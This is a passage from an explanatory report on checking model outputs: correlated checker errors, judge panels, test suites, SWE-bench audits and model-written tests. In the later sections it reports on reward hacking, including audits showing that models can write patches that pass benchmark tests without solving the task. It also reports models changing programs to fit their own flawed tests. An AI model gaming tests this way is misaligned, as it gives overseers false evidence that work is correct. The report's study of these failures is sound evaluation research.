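Another check raises the share of right answers only if the remaining right answers are more likely to pass it than the remaining wrong ones. This is usually true at first. But the surviving errors get harder to reject with every round, and eventually they may pass more often than the surviving right answers.

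Han gives an example with the same errors as before and a mean β of 0.67. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then declines. It is 75% after ten checks, the same as after two, and 62% after twenty. At the fifth check, 75% of the remaining right answers and 74% of the remaining wrong ones pass, so the check is almost useless. At the sixth, the figures are 76% and 78%, so the check removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. By then the checks have already rejected 82% of the right answers.

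β doesn't have to vary for this to happen. If the checker accepts every right answer with probability 0.9, and α varies as in Han's example, checks stop helping after the fourteenth.

A system that generates a new answer after each rejection still has this problem if the attempts are independent, although Han suggests that it doesn't because false rejections then only add time. The answer that is finally accepted comes from the same mix of accepted answers as before. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* separately derives the same result for this kind of loop, and its version still includes the β term.

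Repeated checks are most likely to discard right answers when problems are hard. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models to generate answers and check them, and found that β fell as problems became harder, while α showed no clear trend. Checkers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake. Gupta and Joshi, citing this study, give a false rejection rate of 49.0% for the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% for the easiest. If those rates applied independently to each of five checks, about 97% of right answers to the easiest problems would pass all five, but only 3% of those to the hardest.

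However, some apparent false rejections are mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and the graders had marked correct. Ten contained a critical error that the graders had missed, and another six had minor errors. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 such rejections were baseless.

### A checker from another model family

Repeating a check mostly misses the same errors, so the obvious alternative is to use a different model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest comparison in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. It covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine sets of tasks, including school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication and factual questions. Each checker received a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about it, and judged the answer correct or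 incorrect.

They summarise a pairing of solver and checker in one number, called verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

A checker's gain is its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy p. A checker that raises the share of right answers from 60% to 82% has a gain of 0.22. This is the improvement a user would get by generating new answers until the checker accepts one, with no limit on attempts. A checker can have high accuracy and almost no gain, for example if the solver is nearly always right and the checker accepts everything.

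The paper covers 37 models according to its abstract, but most of its results are based on fewer. Twenty-one of the models are post-trained, meaning they have had further training to follow instructions or reason, and come from four families: Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. The description of the setup also includes 12 base models, which have not had that training, from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. The full list includes four more base models, from the Llama3 family.

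| Analysis | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at solving | All 37 | Generally rises with size |
| Predicted gain against actual retries | 12 small post-trained models, 144 pairings | Good match, closer with ten attempts than with three |
| Self, same-family and cross-family checks | 21 post-trained models | Gain smallest for self-checks, largest across families |
| Similarity of solver and checker | The same 12 models | More similar pairs have more false acceptances |
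| Effect of post-training | All 37, comparing Qwen models before and after | Less gain from self-checks, more across families |

More capable solvers were more accurate checkers overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, gained least from self-checks. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the other two families. Searching for phrases is a crude way to detect checking, but the difference is large.

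Checks also brought larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on factual questions, where checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing one.

One weakness of the comparison of families is that a strong model checking itself is checking a strong solver, while its cross-family average includes weaker ones. A strong solver leaves less room for improvement, since the gain can never exceed 1 − p, and its errors are also harder to find. Zhou and colleagues measured how much harder. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. Part of the difference might arise because the checker and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, but the same pattern appeared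 for nearly all of the 15 checkers and in all three subject areas.

Zhou and colleagues trace the difference to the kind of error. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. When a strong model makes an early mistake, such as missing a case, it argues consistently from that mistake to a wrong conclusion. A stronger checker doesn't necessarily solve this. When checking strong generators, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B improved accuracy by similar amounts, neither by more than about 10 percentage points.

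So solver strength could explain some of the advantage of checking across families, but probably not all of it. Lu and colleagues also measured similarity by the probability each checker assigned to each solver's text, relative to that solver's average over all the checkers. This comes close to comparing different checkers on the same solver. Gain still fell as similarity rose across families, although gain rose slightly with similarity within families. The medical image study by Jin and colleagues, described in the previous section, adjusted for how persuasive each model's errors were and still found that models favoured their own.

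A model's family name is only a rough guide to its similarity to other models. The four DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so some of the study's cross-family pairs are related.

### Panels of judges

A panel of outside checkers might help more than a single one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One hundred people labeled each item, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

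To express how much the judges' errors overlap, Kohli uses a formula from survey sampling:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The number of effective votes from k judges is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges with φ = 0 would count as nine votes. The measured φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The second judge adds 0.44 of a vote, while the last four of the nine together add about 0.2.

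A majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes more cleverly made little difference. To find out which judge is best, a user needs correct answers to test against, which they may not have.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. This error rate matters most to someone who requires every check to accept.

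People disagree on many of the items, so a judge's "error" was sometimes a defensible reading. That can't fully explain why the panel had so few effective votes, because it still had only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It had 1.99 effective votes when judging which of two model responses is better, a task closer to checking. Kohli did not test proofs or code, and newer models have since replaced several of the judges.

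Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.44 for two judges from the same family and 0.39 for two from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, led by Claude and Gemini at 0.60. These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues because the two studies address different questions. Lu and colleagues tested whether a model from another family checks answers better than the solver itself, while Kohli measured how much each further judge adds to an existing group. A user can reasonably conclude that a second model is worth trying, that a ninth rarely is, and that it is better to choose models by their measured overlap in errors than by who made them.

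### Measuring the correlation

Han describes a way to measure this overlap that needs only a set of problems with known answers:

1. Run the generator on the problems and keep its wrong answers.
2. Have the checker judge each wrong answer at least twice, with random sampling turned on so that its verdicts can differ.
3. Calculate m₁, the share of all verdicts that are acceptances, and m₂, the share of wrong answers that both verdicts accept.

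The correlation is then (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁)). Suppose there are 200 wrong answers, and the checker accepts 30 of them twice, 60 once and 110 not at all. It has accepted 120 times in 400 verdicts, so m₁ is 0.30. It accepts 15% of the answers both times, so m₂ is 0.15, compared with 0.09 if the verdicts were independent. The correlation is 0.06/0.21, or 0.29. With 200 answers, the margin of error is about ±0.14. If p is 0.5 and the checker never rejects right answers, an answer accepted twice is right 87% of the time, compared with 92% if the verdicts were independent.

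Two verdicts per answer are not enough to predict what five checks would achieve. A checker could have the same mean α and correlation as in Han's table, but always accept 11% of the errors and accept each of the others with probability 0.21 per check. Two checks would then give the same 87% as in the table, but five would give 90% instead of 95%, and further checks would not improve on that. To find out what five checks achieve, the user has to check each answer five times and count how often all five checks accept it.

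Estimating the ceiling takes even more verdicts. Han's simulations compared a checker that always accepted a particular tenth of the errors with one that accepted those same errors 97% of the time. Only the first has a ceiling, at 91%. The two checkers were almost impossible to tell apart with five verdicts per answer, but could be distinguished with fifty.

The same count works for two different models. Each model gives one verdict per answer, and the share of wrong answers that both accept replaces m₂. Repeating the count on right answers shows how many of them the extra check would discard. The wrong answers must come from the generator being checked, because planted errors or another model's errors may be much easier to catch. A new version of the generator requires a new measurement.

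## Running generated code against tests

Running a program gives evidence that does not depend on how any model reads the requirement. For example, `return sorted(set(xs))` drops the duplicate 3 from the input [3, 1, 3, 2] and returns [1, 2, 3], no matter how many judges accept the code. The strength of that evidence depends on which inputs the tester chooses and where the expected results come from.

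### The procedure

Testing a program takes four steps:

1. Choose the inputs.
2. Obtain the expected results from the test oracle.
3. Run the program on each input in isolation.
4. Compare the results and trace each failure to its cause.

Much of the evidence about testing model-written code comes from SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that uses twelve open-source Python projects. Each task contains an issue (a fault report or change request) and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. The model writes a patch, which is a set of edits to that code, and the developers' own tests serve as the oracle. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two groups of tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The others pass both before and after the developers' fix, so if one fails, the patch has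 broken something else. A patch must pass both groups, and the model has access to neither. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers screen 1,699 of the tasks for unfair tests and unclear issues. The 500 they kept form SWE-bench Verified.

Generated code can delete files, contact other computers or leave altered settings behind, so testers usually run it in a container, an isolated software environment that they can delete afterwards. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench with 731 public tasks, ran its tests in the same container where the model had worked. Changes that the model had made outside its patch, for example to a shared library, could therefore alter the grade. The revised version applies the patch to a fresh copy of the container and runs the tests there.

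A failed test shows that the program and the expected result disagree, but the fault may lie in the program, the expected result or the machine. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the container lacked some security software, so the test framework skipped a test and the grading program counted the skip as a failure. In other tasks, the test runner launched as many as 128 parallel processes on small test files and crashed without running any tests.

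Many such faults show up when the suite is run on a program known to be correct, which should pass, and on the unchanged code, which should fail. Dan and colleagues confirmed both results for all 642 tasks in their revised set. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also run each test separately on the unchanged code. A test that already passes there can show that a patch broke something, but it can't show that the patch resolved the issue.

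### Three sources of expected results

In example-based testing, the tester writes down an input and the exact result it should give, such as [3, 1, 3, 2] and [1, 2, 3, 3] for a sorting function. Such tests are easy to read, but they cover only the cases someone thought of, and the expected result can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, an early set of short programming problems, contained errors.

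In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that every result must satisfy, and a program generates the inputs, often hundreds of them. Sorting a list of integers needs two rules. The result must be in increasing order, and it must contain each integer as many times as the input does. A faulty program might always satisfy the first rule but break the second whenever the list contains a repeated value. If the tester writes only the first rule, no number of generated inputs will expose this fault.

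Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares the results. The second program is the oracle. It can be an older version, an independent solution or, for the sorting task, Python's own `sorted`. The tester doesn't have to work out the expected results, but the comparison also flags differences that the requirement permits. If the task is to sort names without regard to capitals, one program may put "ann" before "Ann" while the other does the reverse, and both are correct. Yao and colleagues cite earlier work that compared model-written patches with reference patches in this way. Reviewers in that work confirmed that the patch was wrong in only 28.6% of the differing cases they examined and could not settle most of the others.

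Yao and colleagues combine the approaches. A language model writes tests from the task description, and the system keeps only those that the reference solution passes, to filter out tests with wrong expected results. When a submission fails a test, a second model checks that the description asks for the behaviour being tested, to avoid penalising a harmless difference.

### Measuring the strength of a suite

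Coverage is the share of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute. Low coverage is a clear warning that the tests may miss bugs. One SWE-Bench Pro task required a cache, but its tests exercised only the error cases, so a cache that never stored anything would pass.

High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests are adequate. The faulty sorting program has only one statement, so a single test with the input [3, 1, 2] executes all of it, and the program passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which describes a method for strengthening the tests of SWE-bench, distinguishes coverage gaps, where the tests never run the affected code, from semantic blind spots, which coverage figures don't reveal because the tests run the code but still accept wrong behaviour.

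Mutation testing measures whether a suite notices faults. The tester makes small changes to a correct program and counts how many of the altered versions, called mutants, the suite rejects. Four mutants of the correct program `return sorted(xs)` are:

| Mutant | Test with [3, 1, 2] | Test with [3, 1, 3, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| `return xs` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `return []` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `return sorted(xs, reverse=True)` | Rejects | Rejects |
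| `return sorted(set(xs))` | Accepts | Rejects |

The first test alone has a mutation score of 75%, and the second scores 100% with or without the first. For these mutants the score equals 1 − α, but α may be quite different for the errors that a language model makes. Some mutants, such as `return sorted(list(xs))`, behave exactly like the original. No test can reject them, so someone has to recognise them and leave them out of the count.

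*SWE-ABS* makes the mutants harder to catch. A language model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and the method then adds tests that reject them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, applied the idea to outputs instead of programs. He corrupted the correct outputs for 40 scientific computing tasks in known ways, such as by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. The grading programs for five of the tasks accepted at least one clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table.

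### What a run of passes shows

Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing a program can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception when a function has finitely many possible inputs, because testing all of them proves it correct.

Dijkstra gave an example, quoted in Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review*, to show that testing every possible input is seldom practical. A circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers has 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. A processor that did a billion multiplications a second would finish in about seven months, but 64-bit integers have 2^128 possible inputs, far too many for any computer to try. A sorting program has infinitely many possible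 inputs, because a list can have any length.

Everything then depends on which inputs the tester tries. Suppose a tester generates random lists of five integers from 1 to 1000 and compares the faulty program's results with those of a correct sort. The program fails only when a list contains a repeated value. The chance that all five values differ is

(999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / 1000^4 ≈ 0.990

so each test has about a 1.0% chance of exposing the fault. The chance that 100 such tests all pass is about 0.37. More than a third of the time, the tester would see 100 passes in a row and accept a wrong program.

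With integers from 0 to 9, the chance that all five differ drops to 0.30, so a single test exposes the fault about 70% of the time. Ten tests would all miss it about six times in a million. Longer lists also expose the fault more often, since about 71% of lists of 50 integers from 1 to 1000 contain a repeat. A tester who suspects that repeated values might cause trouble can include them often. Otherwise, mixing short and long lists and narrow and wide ranges works better than running more tests of one kind.

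A run of passes can also put a limit on how often a program fails. Let θ be the share of inputs on which it fails. If the tester draws n inputs independently, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n passes and no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the program fails on at most about 3/n of inputs. This means that a program with a higher failure rate would have passed all n tests less than 5% of the time. One hundred passes give a limit of 3%, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million passes.

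The limit applies only if the test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs the program will get in use. After 100 passes on lists of numbers from 1 to 1000, the tester would put the failure rate at no more than 3%. That is correct for such lists, where the true rate is 1%. But if the program's users sort lists of five single-digit scores, it will fail on 70% of them.

Edge cases chosen by hand, such as an empty list or a list of identical values, are good for finding faults, but passing them does not justify any figure for the failure rate. To estimate how often users will see a failure, a tester should sample ordinary inputs, whereas a tester looking for faults should favour unusual ones.

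The calculation also assumes that the oracle detects every failure and that the tester did not use the same tests to select the program. If a model writes 20 programs that each fail on 3% of inputs, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes all 100 tests is about 62%.

### Wrong programs that pass

The 3/n limit concerns one program's failures across inputs. Measuring α, the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts, requires running the suite on many programs and finding out by other means which are wrong. Researchers usually identify the wrong programs by writing more tests.

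EvalPlus, an early project by Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), enlarged HumanEval's tests 80-fold. Gupta and Joshi report that pass rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%. HumanEval's problems are single short functions. In later audits, researchers wrote new tests for changes to whole software projects and ran them on patches that had already passed the existing tests. These audits include *UTBoost* (2025), *SWE-ABS*, *SWE-Proof* (2026) and the study by Yao and colleagues. *SWE-ABS* rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches, or about 19.8%, according to counts in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026).

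| Audit | Tasks | Passing patches that the new tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| *UTBoost* | 26 in SWE-bench Verified with weak tests | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS* | SWE-bench Verified | 19.8% |
| *SWE-Proof* | SWE-bench Verified | 26.8% |
| Yao and colleagues | Five benchmarks | 34.4% |

These percentages are shares of the accepted patches, not values of α. Yao and colleagues give enough counts to estimate α. Of 8,862 submissions, 4,487 passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 1,545 of those. If all 4,375 submissions that failed the original tests were wrong, there were 5,920 wrong submissions in total, and α was 1,545/5,920, or about 0.26.

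However, a patch that fails a new test is not necessarily wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, another set of short problems, but failed an extended set, only about half were wrong. *SWE-Proof* counted any test that the reference patch passed and the model's patch failed. This is differential testing, and it may penalise harmless differences. Yao and colleagues guard against this, but their result still depends on a model's interpretation of the task.

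The standard used to judge submissions can greatly change the measured error rate. On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing submissions, while Rajan confirmed only 12 of 1,344 patches (0.9%) as wrong. In Rajan's audit, 542 patches gave a different result from the reference on something the instructions required. Two models screened those patches independently, and both called 47 wrong. A stricter model review then confirmed 12 and found another 15 unclear. The two studies examined different submissions, and Rajan describes his count as a lower bound. Even so, the gap is so wide that the real error rate on DeepSWE is largely unknown.

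Deliberate attempts to pass without solving the task succeed more often. Rajan found that the tests for 22.4% of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference, rising to 57.8% when a stronger model wrote the patches. An earlier version of the paper gave 28.6% instead of the corrected 22.4%, and Gupta and Joshi's survey repeats the older figure as 28.5%. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the rates measure how often the tests can be passed this way, not how often models submit such patches in ordinary use.

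### Right programs that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4% had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

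In one task, the model had to add support for Python's type annotations to a diagram tool. The developers' fix happened to include a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests imported it by name, so any solution without a function of that name failed before any test ran. In another task, the developers had fixed three faults in one change, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

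The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it corresponds to 82 problems, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed, whereas Epoch AI had estimated 5–10%. Passing an unfair test can also be a sign of memorization, because a model that remembers the developers' function names can pass where a good programmer would fail. OpenAI found that the models it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some tasks.

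OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter selected 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. Agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Engineers, working five to a task, classed 249 (34.1%) as broken, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. A separate audit of the full set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15–24% of the tasks as unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests.

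Dan and colleagues then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. The table groups them by main fault.

| Fault | Tasks | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or container decides the result | 247 | Right patches fail |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Right patches fail |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Incomplete patches pass |
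| Instructions give away the tests or solution | 22 | Task is too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Right patches fail |
| Miscellaneous | 21 | – |

The 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but this figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 of them, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often just to stop the grader from running unrelated tests.

For each rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the text alone. The team kept the new wording only if that solution passed the hidden tests. Anyone who suspects that a test suite is too strict can use the same check, since it shows whether the suite accepts a correct program written independently. The check does not detect weak tests. The engineers discarded most of the tasks with insufficient tests and added almost no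 new ones, and Rajan later found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the revised set.

### Why the errors run both ways

Many different programs can usually meet a requirement, but developers tend to write tests alongside one of them. OpenAI notes that developers wrote the tests in these benchmarks to confirm one specific change, not to define what any acceptable solution must do. Such tests leave out behaviour the developers took for granted and include details specific to their own version.

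A single test can both reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. A test for the sorting task might import a function called `merge` from the program being tested, because the tester's own solution has a helper with that name, and then check the result for [3, 1, 2]. It would reject `return sorted(xs)`, which is correct but doesn't define `merge`. It would also accept a program that defines `merge` and sorts the list but drops repeated values, because [3, 1, 2] has none.

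Adding tests lowers α, but it can also lower β. Before reporting results, *SWE-ABS* inspected its new tests for all 500 Verified tasks and found 53 tasks where some tests were tied to particular behaviour of the reference patch. It revised or removed those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* therefore recommends judging a strengthened suite by both the wrong patches it catches and the correct alternatives it still accepts. The audits that rerun only passing patches, including that of Yao and colleagues, measure only the wrong patches caught, so they can only lower a model's score.

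### Passing tests and merging the code

A project's maintainers judge code by more than whether it passes the tests. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared the two standards in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

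Maintainers disagree about which changes to merge, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They would have merged only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches.

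This does not show that α is close to one half. Some patches failed to resolve the issue or broke other code, but others had only poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Those others count as false acceptances only if the requirement was to produce code that the project could keep, rather than just to fix the fault. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

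The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This is far below the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing, which would be more likely to have unfair tests.

### The program as it actually runs

A proof about source code covers every input, but tests have the advantage of running the actual program on an actual machine. For example, Python stores compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if the source file's size and timestamp appear unchanged. In some SWE-Bench Pro runs, a version-control command used by the model left compiled copies of the old code that passed this check, so Python ran the old code even though the source contained the patch. A proof about the patched source would have been valid but would not have applied to the code that ran.

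Running a program can also reveal a missing library, a file with the wrong line endings, or a need for more memory than the machine has. *Dijkstra's Aircraft* (Brucker, 2016) compares choosing between testing and verification to choosing which aircraft to take, and few passengers would board one that engineers had proved correct on paper but never flown.

This advantage depends on how closely the test environment resembles the real one. Tests in a container without network access cannot show how a program behaves when a connection drops halfway through a download, and tests on a developer's computer may not reveal that a library is missing from the customer's computer.

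## Tests written by a model and code fitted to tests

A passing test is evidence that a program is correct only if an error in the program could have made it fail. If a model writes both the program and its tests, it may put the same mistake in both, and the tests won't catch it. Passing is also weaker evidence if someone chose the program because it passed or trained the model on test results.

### Generating code and tests together

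Writing tests is slow, so people often leave it to the model. The model writes one or more programs and some tests, a computer runs the tests, and the model then uses the results to repair a program or pick the best one.

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used one model to write many programs and many tests for each problem. The method groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, scores each group by multiplying its number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and returns a program from the highest-scoring group. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, this raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%.

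The method assumes that the model produces programs and tests independently, and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. Suppose a model writes ten sorting programs and ten tests. Four of the programs are right, the other six are each wrong in a different way, and four of the tests have the right expected result. The right programs form a group that scores at least 4 × 4 = 16, while each wrong program is alone in its group and scores at most 1 × 10 = 10, so the method picks a right program even though most are wrong.

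Suppose the six wrong programs all drop repeated values, every test input contains a repeated value, and the six wrong tests all check that the repeats are removed. The wrong group scores 6 × 6 = 36 and the right one 16. Ranking by agreement favours the most common reading of the requirement, even if it is wrong.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) has a model repair its own code. The model runs its program, explains the code in ordinary language and revises it. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on two benchmarks that supply unit tests, but by only 2–3% on Spider, a database-query benchmark without them. This gap is what one would expect if most of the benefit came from tests the model had not written, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

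### One misreading in both places

Suppose again that a model takes "sorted order" to mean that each value appears once. It writes `return sorted(set(xs))` and a test that expects [1, 2, 3] for the input [3, 1, 3, 2], so the program passes. The table shows the result of running each program against each version of the test.

| Program | Test expects [1, 2, 3, 3] | Test expects [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
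| `return sorted(xs)` | Passes | Fails |
| `return sorted(set(xs))` | Fails | Passes |

Suppose the model misreads this requirement in 20% of sessions. If it writes the program and the test in the same session, the program passes whether or not the model misread the requirement. If it writes them in separate sessions, a correct program passes 80% of the time and one based on the misreading passes 20% of the time. Of the programs that pass, 94% are correct, compared with 80% of all programs before testing.

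The response to a failed test matters as much. In this example, 32% of programs fail, and half of those are correct. If the model always changes the program to fit the test, it fixes the incorrect half and breaks the correct half, so 80% of all programs end up correct, the same share as without testing. To keep the benefit of testing, someone has to check the requirement and decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

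### How good model-written tests are

In the *VerifierBench* study, described earlier, Yin and colleagues had 19 models write programs that check other agents' work. Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. The gap between the two rates was small when the checkers only had to inspect which functions an agent had called, and on those tasks they accepted an average of 79.2% of valid solutions. That average was 40.2% when they judged code changes and 27.7% when they judged the state in which an agent had left a system.

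To find out why, Yin and colleagues read 16 checkers that had rejected valid solutions. Each imposed a condition that the task did not. In one retail task, the checker identified office items from a list of keywords that left out headphones, so it miscounted the items and rejected all nine valid solutions. The models had tested their checkers on trial solutions before submitting them. For eight of the 16, every trial solution met the unjustified condition. The other eight never accepted a valid trial solution. The researchers chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases do not show how common each cause is.

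Reasoning for longer changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score by about one point or less. On 32 customer-service tasks, the model was allowed 20 trial executions per task. With longer reasoning, it used all 20 before writing any checker in 30 runs in one setup, compared with none at low effort.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ordinary test suites separate right patches from wrong ones. Coding agents wrote tests for 619 software tasks, and the researchers ran them on 82,579 patches from various agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20% of the right ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.12% of the wrong patches and accepted 76.47% of the right ones. If p were 0.6 on every task, at least 87% of the patches accepted by Sol's tests would be right, compared with at least 82% for Opus's.

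The best suites, also Sol's, classified every patch correctly in only 9.21% of tasks. This standard is strict, since a task has about 133 patches on average and a suite fails if it misclassifies one. The researchers had also removed tasks whose issues models could easily reproduce. They counted a patch as correct if it passed the project's official tests, which can themselves be wrong. In one task, the official tests checked the order of a list of network addresses, the model's test required an error when the list was empty, and the issue mentioned neither requirement.

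Rajan reported the worst figure, using tests that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to reject particular wrong patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the developers' correct patch. The six defective tests he examined closely had mundane faults, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation. The tests covered only 11 tasks from two projects, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

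All three studies found that model-written tests often reject correct work. This is consistent with the worry about shared misreadings, because the solutions usually came from someone other than the test's author. A test with the incorrect expected output [1, 2, 3] rejects another author's correct program but accepts a faulty program in which the test's own author made the same mistake. A model that tests its own code therefore probably accepts faulty programs more often than these studies found.

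### Choosing a program because it passed

Even good tests written by someone else become less reliable when people use them to select programs. If a model keeps writing programs until one passes, the number of attempts doesn't change the chance that the accepted program is right for a given task. Across tasks, though, the extra attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where right programs are rare and a program that passes is therefore more likely to be wrong.

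In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, the model's programs are correct 50% of the time on 50 tasks and 1% of the time on the other 50. The tests accept every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones.

| Attempts allowed per task | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 77% |
| 3 | 42.7 | 17.4 | 71% |
| 10 | 48.6 | 35.6 | 58% |
| No limit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50% |

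Raising the limit from three attempts to ten adds about six right programs and 18 wrong ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is three attempts, even without counting the compute used by extra attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in real programs. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem with each model, accepted those that passed the original tests, and checked the accepted programs against the extended tests. When they penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model, it could be zero if the penalty was high. Weaker models' passing programs were also wrong more often, so in many cases a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match one attempt by a stronger model. A minority of problems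 with poor tests caused most of the effect, which suggests improving those tests before generating more attempts.

Programs selected by tests are also used as training data. Rajan examined a public collection of model-written patches. Its makers had kept the patches because they passed the tests, and had used them to train a coding model. Of 873 patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the issue. A model reviewed these and judged 60, or 6.9% of the 873, to be wrong fixes. The same procedure put the share of wrong fixes at 5.4% in a second collection, and a similar but stricter one put it at 2.3% in a third, though no person checked the verdicts.

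### Training on test results

Reinforcement learning goes further than selection by using the test results to change the model. The model writes several answers to each task, a checker scores each one 1 or 0, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If the checker scores an answer wrongly, the model can learn something false.

Gupta and Joshi, in their survey, describe the effect of random errors with a single factor:

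J = 1 − (false acceptance rate) − (false rejection rate)

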